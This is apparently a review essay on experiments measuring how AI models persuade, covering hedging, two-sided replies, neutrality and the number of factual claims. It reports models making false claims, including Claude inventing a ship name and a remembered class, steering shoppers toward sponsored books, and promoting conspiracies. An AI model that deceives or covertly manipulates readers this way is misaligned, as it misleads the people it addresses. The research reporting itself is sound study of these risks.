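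### Whether AI persuaders hedge

An AI assistant may hedge by default but write differently when told to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human persuaders. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone, and the other 708 chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned more if the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

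Compliance, the share of questions on which quiz takers chose the persuader's answer, was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with paid human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 3.5 points when persuaders argued for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%) and about 10 points when they argued for the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%).

The human persuaders used hedging terms about 40% more often than Claude and DeepSeek v3, a model the researchers tested in a follow-up study. Both models used more maximizers than the humans did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were more persuasive partly because they expressed more conviction. They cite earlier research on the "confidence heuristic", people's tendency to assume that a confident speaker knows more.

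To test this, they ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups could be explained by a feature of their behavior. The analysis estimates how much more or less Claude used the feature than the humans did, and how much quiz takers' compliance changed with persuaders' use of it. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of Claude's lead that the feature could explain.

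Claude hedged less than the human persuaders, but persuaders who hedged less did not win more compliance (p = 0.29), so hedging did not appear to explain Claude's 7.9-point lead in compliance. Claude also used fewer boosters than the humans, but boosters had no relation to compliance. Maximizers did help explain the lead, accounting for about 1.4 points in a model that included five features at once. Length accounted for 4.8 points, but that estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

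The conviction explanation therefore rests on maximizers, words like "absolutely", because the lack of hedges contributes nothing detectable to it. The case for maximizers is also weak. Claude used about 0.15 more of them per 100 words and wrote roughly 700 words over a quiz of ten conversations, so it used about one extra maximizer per quiz, which can hardly have changed many answers. The extra maximizers more likely reflect some broader difference in how Claude argued, and Liu and colleagues say that maximizers may stand in for features they didn't measure. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude, yet its overall compliance was not significantly higher than that of the human persuaders.

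Counting words from these lists misses much of a text's conviction. The list of maximizers has only eight entries and doesn't include "definitely", so the count left out all three times Claude used the word in a sample chat about which country lies southeast of Australia. When Claude added that New Zealand was "definitely the right answer", the count included "right" as a booster. In another chat, Claude falsely told a quiz taker that Darwin's ship was actually HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class, without using any maximizers or hedges. A flat statement already expresses complete certainty, so counting words like "absolutely" can't measure how sure a text sounds.

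Sounding sure also had a drawback. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Among quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance fell from 72.6% before the episode to 60.5% afterwards. With human persuaders, it barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after). Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount a persuader they had caught being wrong, and they cite earlier findings that confidence stops helping once a speaker's claims prove false.

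Confident claims have more of an advantage in the quiz than in a polarized thread. Most quiz takers didn't know the answer, couldn't look it up and had no reason beyond the money to care which answer was true. The rent-control poster thinks she already knows the answer, so a confident claim that caps help families may look as wrong to her as the confident claim about Darwin's ship did to someone who knew it was the Beagle.

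### Two studies that disagree about conviction

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines the same markers in conversations about British policy. Its AI persuaders, newer models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinions more than every group of human persuaders, from ordinary online workers to champion debaters. Like Claude in the quiz, the models used fewer hedges than the humans, but they also used fewer boosters and maximizers. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made.

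The two studies disagree less than they first seem to. In both, the AI hedged less than people did, and hedging did not explain the AI's advantage in either. They differ over maximizers, and several differences between the experiments could account for that.

One possible reason the two experiments differ is that they compared the AI with different kinds of human writers. The human persuaders in the quiz wrote about 14 words per question, and a reply as short as "new Zealand sounds better" leaves little room for a word like "absolutely". The debaters and canvassers in the policy conversations wrote far more, and people who argue for a living or for a prize may well use emphatic words. An AI could write the same way in both experiments and still be more emphatic than the quiz persuaders and less emphatic than the debaters.

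The models, their instructions and the tasks also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information, which encourages facts over emphasis. A quiz question has one correct answer that the reader can't check, so a confident tone may be the best clue. In a 14-minute conversation about policy, readers see dozens of claims and can judge the case by how well supported it seems.

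The number of maximizers in a message could also be related to the number of claims. Claude's messages in the quiz were about five times as long as the humans' and presumably contained more facts. Liu and colleagues did not count claims, so if confident persuaders also tend to make more of them, some of the apparent effect of maximizers would be due to the claims. The quiz results would then fit Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation quite well.

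My best reading of the two together would be wrong if hedges mattered in a way that word counts can't detect, for example if one "probably" on the central claim affected persuasiveness more than ten elsewhere. An experiment could test this by showing people AI messages that make the same claims, with hedges randomly included or left out.

### Hedging the other side

Counting hedges also doesn't show where they fall. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that AI models instructed to steer shoppers toward sponsored books praised those books and hedged the others. The models attached caveats, warnings or dampening language to non-sponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. The gap shrank to 38 points when the instructions called for subtle persuasion. Models instructed only to display the products described sponsored and other books in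 much the same way.

A reply can use hedges to favor one side without making a false statement. For example, a reply about rent control could say, "Rent caps keep families in their homes. Some economists suggest they might possibly reduce construction in certain cases." All its hedges are on the opposing argument, but a count of hedging words would rate the reply as cautious and moderate, and a reader skimming the thread might see it that way too. The same hedges on the claim about families would favor the other side. Neither the r/ChangeMyView studies nor the two comparisons of AI and human persuaders separated hedges on the writer's own claims from hedges on the opponent's, so their averages may combine opposite effects.

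### Hedged answers from AI assistants

Most experiments that add hedges to AI text use questions with correct answers, and the researchers usually want people to rely less on the AI when it is likely to be wrong. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, summarize two such studies, by Kim et al. (2024) and Xu et al. (2025). People adjusted their reliance on an AI according to how confident it appeared, and reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve their trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

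Hedges can raise trust in the assistant while lowering agreement with the particular answer that carries the hedge. That would suit someone who runs a help service, but someone who posts a single reply in a thread loses agreement immediately and may never return to benefit from the trust.

The benefit also depends on the hedges being reliable, and by default they often weren't. Tao and colleagues had people rate how confident thousands of hedged statements sounded, from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to train a small program that converts wording into a confidence score, and compared its scores with how often each model was right. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence that GPT-5-mini's wording conveyed differed from its accuracy by 48 percentage points on average. Telling the model to hedge when it was uncertain cut the gap to 34 points.

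An earlier paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found that models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty and that people relied too much on wrong answers as a result. This is consistent with the idea that assistants hedge a lot, because hedges serve different purposes. An assistant may soften an opinion about rent control out of politeness or policy, then give the wrong date for a rent law without any qualification. A reader who uses its hedges to judge what is true would doubt the opinion and trust the date.

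The wording of the hedge also matters, and experimenters have used very different kinds. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested six AI answers to each claim in a fact-checking experiment. The researchers wrote neutral answers with little or much detail, then added either hedges or expressions of certainty such as "Undoubtedly". This design suits the dispute over conviction because it varies the amount of information and the confidence separately. But its hedges included "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". A reply with those phrases declines to answer, whereas the rent-control reply still takes a side when it says "probably". If "I cannot provide a definitive answer" persuades people less, that tells us little about the effect of "probably".

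The experiments on opinions in the previous section don't show how hedges affect persuasiveness. Okoso and colleagues tested more and less certain versions of an argument on too few readers to detect anything but a large difference. In Argyle and colleagues' gun-control rewrites, the extra hedges came with politeness and acknowledgment, so their effects can't be separated.

A hedge may also affect what readers do next. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on how finely an AI specifies its uncertainty, which recorded whether people accepted the AI's answer and whether they opened its links or searched the web themselves. An experiment that measured only agreement would count a reader who went to check the answer as unpersuaded. In the rent-control thread, a reader who sees "probably" might look up what happened in a city that capped rents, and what she finds could leave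 her more or less convinced.

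## Replies that give both sides

A two-sided reply about rent control includes an argument that a curious reader would otherwise have to look up. The writer can answer that argument, concede it, or present it alongside the case for rent caps without taking a side. A writer can also avoid the question.

| What the writer does | Wording |
|---|---|
| Answers the other side | Rent caps discourage some landlords from building, but cities can exempt new buildings from the cap. Caps also stop sudden increases from forcing families out, so children stay in their schools. |
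| Concedes a point | Rent caps discourage some landlords from building. They also stop sudden increases from forcing families out, so children stay in their schools. |
| Lists both cases and stops | Supporters say that rent caps stop sudden increases from forcing families out. Opponents say that caps discourage landlords from building. |
| Declines to take a position | Rent control is a complicated issue, and I'd rather not take a side. |

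Writers who answer or concede the point about building still want rent caps. A writer who lists both cases may favor caps, oppose them or have no opinion. An AI assistant without special instructions would probably write something like a list of both cases, because its developers' policies on even-handedness discourage it from volunteering opinions.

### Answering the other side

In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe averaged the results of more than a hundred experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the averages as correlations, where 0 means that both kinds of message persuaded equally well. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Those that mentioned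 opposing arguments without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages (−0.05 across 65 studies).

If ratings have the 30-point standard deviation assumed earlier, a message that answers the opposing argument gains about 5 points over a one-sided message, and one that only concedes it loses about 3. On these averages, a writer who concedes that caps discourage building could gain about 8 points by adding that cities can exempt new buildings. The gain would probably be smaller in a real thread, where a whole reply may shift opinions by less than 8 points.

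The difference makes sense because the rent-control poster probably knows the argument about building already, and a reply that answers it deals with one of her reasons for disagreeing. A reply that only mentions the argument reminds her of that reason and gives a new objection to silent readers who had never thought of it. The earlier *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* also found that messages that answered objections were the most persuasive and those that left them unanswered were the least. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment that used 17 different messages, found the same order.

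Conceding a point might make the writer seem honest. O'Keefe found that unanswered concessions in advertisements raised credibility without changing persuasiveness. Advertisers may seem more credible when they admit a flaw because people expect them to hide it. On other topics, unanswered concessions made no significant difference to credibility and reduced persuasion, while answering objections increased both. In *The impact of refutation on credibility*, an experiment with 853 teenagers, messages against binge drinking and marijuana were also more credible when they answered the opposing arguments. The size of the benefit depended on the topic and on whether the arguments were emotional or rational.

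A later re-analysis makes these averages look less useful for predicting what any one reply will do. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) took all 107 comparisons from the 1999 meta-analysis, with 20,111 participants, and found an average correlation of −0.002 between giving both sides and persuading. That average combines messages that answer objections with messages that don't, and their effects roughly cancel out. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from −0.277 to 0.273.

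Sorting the studies into narrower groups rarely made the direction of the effect predictable. Across the many message choices they reviewed, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 intervals for studies that shared some feature of the message or audience, and 90 of them included both positive and negative values. Answering the argument about building is still a reasonable choice, but it could easily fail in a particular thread.

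### Listing both cases and stopping

The messages in O'Keefe's studies still argued for one side, so the figures don't apply directly to a reply that lists both cases. The nearest evidence is on messages that leave out their conclusion. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that messages with an explicit conclusion were more persuasive than the same messages without one, with a correlation of about 0.10 across 17 studies. This was true for people who already agreed and for people who didn't. A reply that lists opposing arguments without a conclusion would presumably move readers even less toward either side.

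Readers tend to like answers that give both sides when they know that an AI wrote them. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected ratings from 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions, ranging from neutral to heated, from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

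| Average approval (0 to 1) | People on the conservative side of an issue | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that argues their side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Answer that argues the opposing side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Approval fell only slightly when the answer covered both sides, and by almost the same amount among people on each side. Agreement that the answer was "fair" dropped by 2% or less. The exceptions were issues on which some people think the other side doesn't deserve a hearing. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on shifting police funding to social services. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Complaints about false balance were more common for balanced answers, but participants gave very low scores to only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 14% of one-sided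 answers.

Approval might be lower in a thread. These participants judged an answer to someone else's question, while the rent-control poster would read the list as a public response to her own opinion. The models' default answers to heated prompts also got lower approval than their answers to neutral ones. A reader may like the list because it doesn't challenge her view.

Readers can also see a slant in text that aims to be neutral. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that people in an earlier study preferred more neutral AI answers but saw a leftward slant across models. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the liberal side approved more of the default answers from every model except Grok. GPT's default answers had the largest gap, with approval of 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the other side, while the balanced answer had almost no gap.

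### Declining to take a position

People who refuse to take a side often lose trust. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments on this with 4,383 participants, all about human speakers. Participants usually assumed that a person who wouldn't take a side secretly disagreed with the audience. In one scenario, a politician at a town hall says she can't take a side on whether to remove Confederate statues. Participants who read that her constituents were liberal guessed she was conservative on the issue, and those who read that her constituents were conservative guessed she was liberal.

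Silver and Shaw found the same distrust among strangers playing for money. They had 600 Americans state a view on gun ownership and then learn that a partner agreed, disagreed or declined to take a side. On a 7-point scale, trust averaged 5.27 for partners who agreed, 5.07 for those who disagreed and 4.20 for those who declined. In the game that followed, participants cooperated about as often with partners who declined (71%) as with those who disagreed (73%). But when another 402 people could pick their partner, 61% picked someone who disagreed with them over someone who had declined to take a side.

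Giving a reason reduced the distrust. In another experiment, 548 people imagined that friends who mostly shared their view asked a new acquaintance about gun control.

| The acquaintance's answer | Trust | Seems informed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly disagrees with the group | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declines: doesn't know enough | 5.04 | 2.79 |
| Declines: there are good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
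| Declines: doesn't discuss politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declines without a reason | 4.46 | 4.33 |

The acquaintance who saw good arguments on both sides seemed the best informed but was less trusted than the open opponent. This suggests that someone who posts "I'd rather not take a side" in the rent-control thread would do better to add the arguments, which makes the reply much more like the list. Silver and Shaw's speakers were also answering a question, and someone who joins an argument unasked to say they have no position may seem even stranger.

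Participants were bothered by the suspicion of a hidden opinion. Their trust in a businesswoman running for office was 5.02 when they learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral on border security, and 3.04 when they did not. Their trust in a businesswoman who openly disagreed with them was 5.21.

Newer research by Gabrielle Adams of the University of Virginia and her colleagues, also in eleven studies, found a similar pattern in moral judgments. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, quotes Adams as saying that people see someone who claims neutrality as "basically as immoral as someone who holds an opposing viewpoint". According to the Rotman School of Management, where two of her co-researchers work, participants judged people who left the conversation altogether about as favorably as people who agreed with them. In a thread,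 leaving the conversation means not posting.

This distrust seems to conflict with Stray and colleagues' finding that people approved of balanced AI answers. One difference is that those answers contained arguments, whereas most of Silver and Shaw's speakers offered none. Another is that readers may not suspect an AI of hiding an opinion to protect its reputation. If so, readers could approve of a list of arguments for both sides from an assistant but distrust the same list from an account that looks like a person, because they might wonder which side the writer is really on.

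People can be suspicious of an AI too, which makes it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

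In the control group, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and the share of people who gave up the belief dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had read that warning wrote more and argued more, so it made them resist rather than tune out. ChatGPT argued for one side in every group, so the result is about a reputation for neutrality, not balanced wording. An account that posts balanced lists for a while and then argues hard for one side could probably benefit from such a reputation.

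### What ordinary AI conversations do to opinions

Researchers studying persuasion usually tell a model to persuade. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, instead tested assistants in nearly their default state, which is closer to a calm, even-handed tone. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and to one of 12 policy topics. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model as a "discussion partner", while the control group talked to it about travel. Participants rated proposals on a 0–10 scale before and after the conversation.

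Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said the AI had changed their views. Individual ratings moved an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, and people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so some of the movement is noise.

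To test whether the changes were desirable, Hewitt and colleagues compared them with the results of four deliberative polls, in which Stanford researchers gave representative groups of citizens balanced briefing materials and had them discuss the same proposals with each other and with competing experts. Proposals that gained support in these polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), and it did not appear in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and compelling than most of the others.

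The AI conversations left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican almost unchanged (+0.03, p = 0.71), whereas the deliberative polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on the same scale. The spread of individual opinions shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the AI conversations, although the growth was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07).

Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may give people the answers they want to hear, which a roomful of political opponents is less likely to do. If that is right, the result may not carry over to threads. A public reply might please the original poster, but the same text can't suit every silent reader.

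*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment, run twice in Britain with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which an AI bot added missing arguments to group discussions. Groups of four or five strangers spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the discussion with a prepared list of arguments and posted one that nobody had mentioned, in a message starting with "Have you considered". The researchers presented the bot as a moderator in some groups and as an ordinary participant in others.

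Not counting the bot's own messages, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments in the first study, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, they raised between 16.2 and 17.4, compared with 15.4. However, the bot supplied three arguments per discussion and the groups raised only one or two extra, so people may just have repeated or answered what it posted. The gain was also less reliable when the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, with or without an AI label. In the second study, a bot in that role did not significantly increase the number of arguments each person made.

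People did not feel better represented in these wider discussions, and in the second study they rated representativeness lower in three of the four versions with the bot, by roughly 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. Vuk and colleagues suggest that some of the bot's arguments didn't fit the conversation and felt like interruptions. They measured which arguments people used, not whether anyone changed their mind, and chose a topic on which few people have fixed views. The rent-control poster might react more strongly than their participants did to a bot that keeps asking whether she has considered the families.

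### When moving toward the middle counts as persuasion

The percentage-point shift can be zero even when readers move toward the middle. Suppose half the readers of a thread rate their support for rent caps at 20 and half at 80. After reading a balanced reply, the opponents move to 30 and the supporters to 70. The average is 50 before and after, so the shift is zero. To detect the move toward the middle, researchers have to measure the spread of opinions or the gap between the two camps, as Hewitt and colleagues did.

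Whether this is persuasion depends on what the reply argues for. A list of both sides' arguments takes no position on rent caps, but it implies that both sides have a reasonable case, and a reader who moves from 20 to 30 has partly accepted that. The change can also favor one side if most readers start on the other. Suppose 90% of the readers are at 20 and 10% are at 80, and everyone again moves 10 points toward the middle. Average support for caps rises from 26 to 34. In a thread full of opponents, the balanced reply would raise support about as much as a strong piece of advocacy for caps.

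Hewitt and colleagues suggest judging such changes by the process that produced them rather than by their direction, because people who disagree about rent control may still agree that an open discussion with balanced information is a fair way to change minds. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls, since a model could lead people to similar opinions by worse means, or might sometimes inform them better than a poll does. Deliberation doesn't always lead to the middle, since a group that learns more about a proposal may end up firmly for it.

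Measuring a move toward the middle also requires a good comparison group, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they read. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) uses an experiment by Walter (2025) as a case study for its research software. Walter compared a chatbot meant to depolarize people's opinions on US support for Ukraine with one meant to confirm them, and followed up after a month. Both groups talked to an AI about the same issue, so a difference between them must come from how the chatbot responded to their opinions. The follow-up matters because effects on how people regard their opponents can fade, as the gains in respect did in Argyle and colleagues' gun-control conversations.

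### Choosing which arguments to include

A summary can give each side the same space and still favor one of them. One about rent caps might read, "Supporters say that rent caps keep children in their schools. Opponents say that caps cut into landlords' profits." Each side gets one sentence, and people on each side do make these arguments. But the summary leaves out the opponents' better argument, that caps lead to fewer homes, so a reader who is new to the subject will probably side with the supporters.

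Researchers who prepare balanced material face the same problem. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and that nobody can do so from a "view from nowhere". Vuk and colleagues built their bot's list of ideas from a survey of 66 experts in politics, universities and civil society. The list contained only mainstream ideas, and they think this may have made people with fringe opinions feel less represented.

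The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected are a partial check on whether the model chose arguments fairly. Both sides approved of the balanced answers about equally, so neither side, on average, seems to have thought that the model had picked weak arguments for it. But someone who has never heard the argument about building won't notice if it is left out. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's view that people should meet opposing opinions "in their most plausible and persuasive form". A stricter test would be to ask well-informed opponents of rent control whether the summary makes their case as they would make it.

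Giving both sides equal space is also a choice. DiGiuseppe and Robison treated belief in the benefits of rent control as a misconception because it conflicts with the consensus among economists. If that consensus is right, a reply that gives each side one sentence makes expert opinion look more divided than it is. But a reply that divides its space according to expert opinion would mostly argue against rent control, and supporters would call it biased.

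Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to favor carbon taxes, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Rent control raises both a question of fact, whether caps reduce building, and a question of values, how much that matters compared with families keeping their homes. A reply could state the evidence on building plainly and give both sides only on how to weigh it, though some supporters of caps would see even that as taking sides.

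## Short replies compared with long conversations

None of the rent-control replies above is much longer than 30 words. The experiments in which AI has changed political opinions the most used far more text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of conversations about British policy, the models averaged 294 words per message over about six and a half exchanges, so a participant received roughly 1,900 words.

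In chatbot experiments, researchers pay participants to read, and each participant talks to the AI alone and states her own objections, which the AI can then answer. In a thread, the AI answers the original poster, so its reply may not address a silent reader's objection, and dozens of other replies compete for her attention. Results from chatbot experiments therefore need several corrections before they apply to threads.

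### AI models against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the three experiments on politics, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

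| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders were competitive debaters and professional canvassers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, had about eight hours of paid research time, and earned more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. The best could also win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in the job.

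The best individual human result, from a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, that results with such small sums may not be good evidence about larger donations.

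### An AI held to human length

To find out where the AI's lead came from, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment.

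The AI normally answered in under a second. The researchers also tested it under a restriction, in which it wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one, much as the debaters did. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

AI replies may have an advantage over human ones in threads, where many comments are about 55 words long. The restricted AI had no advantage over coached champion debaters, but it shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as ordinary online workers, who are probably more like most commenters.

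It also had about six messages, or roughly 350 words, to do this and could respond to what the participant had just written, whereas a single comment gets one attempt. The researchers changed length and speed together, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. Speed should matter little to someone who reads a finished reply hours later.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of fact-checkable claims it made. A claim like "Rents in this city rose 30% in two years" counts even if it is false, but a value statement like "families deserve security" does not. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

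The researchers compared 13 groups of conversations that differed in who did the persuading. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups in average opinion shift (R² = 0.89). It would predict one reader's response far less well, because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between people.

This relation is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims comes with the same gain. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the pattern also holds for very short texts, adding a second claim to a one-claim comment would help as much as adding 20 claims to a conversation that already had 20. This is an extrapolation, because none of the 13 groups consisted of single comments.

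Participants' ratings fit the explanation. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. It lowered their ratings of how understood they felt, and how much they enjoyed the conversation, by only 6 or 7 points. They rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more humanlike, which could matter in a thread where readers are looking for bots.

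The comparison between coached debaters and the restricted AI fits less well. If 1.6 extra claims was a 54% increase, the debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they persuaded people as well as the restricted AI did with 12. Each claim may be more persuasive coming from a person than from an AI, or the number of claims may partly reflect something else, such as length. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the numbers of claims and words in one model, claims predicted persuasion better. But they randomly assigned only the restriction, which changed both.

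*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides better evidence that information itself persuades. Across more than 91,000 conversations about British politics, the researchers randomly gave 19 models one of eight instructions on how to argue. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values shifted opinions less than those told only to be persuasive.

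The instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Telling a model about the participant's opinions or background added only about 0.4 points in total, which matters for threads because an AI there knows almost nothing about most of its readers.

It is unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader, or readers may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If readers need to find the argument that suits them, a thread with fifty people's comments may already contain it, and an AI reply helps only if it adds something new. But if the number of claims itself impresses readers, a detailed reply would stand out among one-line comments.

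### True and false claims

The 2026 experiments suggest that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (an R² of 0.89 compared with 0.75). Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Those whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were associated as strongly as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

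In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. Models seem to make more false claims when they pack in more information. When GPT-4o was told to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all conditions, 81% of claims were accurate.

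*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When the models were free to lie, they could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the conspiracy. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy, and later corrections undid the effect of the arguments for it.

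In one experiment, participants who had talked to an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory wrote much better mock social media posts afterward, while an AI that argued for it had little effect on participants' posts. If the same holds outside the experiment, false AI claims may change what people privately believe more than what they write in a thread.

In a thread, unlike in a private chat, other people can also challenge the AI's claims. If an AI comment gives a false figure for rents, an opponent may post the right one underneath. Long messages full of claims give opponents more to attack, so the strategy that works best in private might do less well in public. None of these experiments showed the AI's claims to an audience that could reply.

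### A single message or a conversation

In the 2025 experiments, some participants only read a persuasive AI-written message of about 200 words, the study's closest equivalent to a comment. Conversations were more persuasive than these messages by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or 11, so a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

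A seven-point effect is large for a 200-word message, and the effect in a thread is probably smaller. Participants had no other comments to read, and they gave their opinion right after reading the message. The message also addressed them, while a reply in a thread usually addresses someone else.

Conversation makes an AI more persuasive partly because of how people behave toward it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they didn't expect to change its mind. Arguing makes people rehearse reasons for their own view, so those who argued less were easier to persuade. The AI lost this advantage over a supposed human when participants received a one-way message they couldn't answer, and people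 who read a thread without replying are in much the same position.

Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders found no overall difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz experiment that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders. The AI's average lead was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), or 0.6 points with the 30-point standard deviation assumed earlier. Results varied widely between the studies, and the newest models in them were from early 2025.

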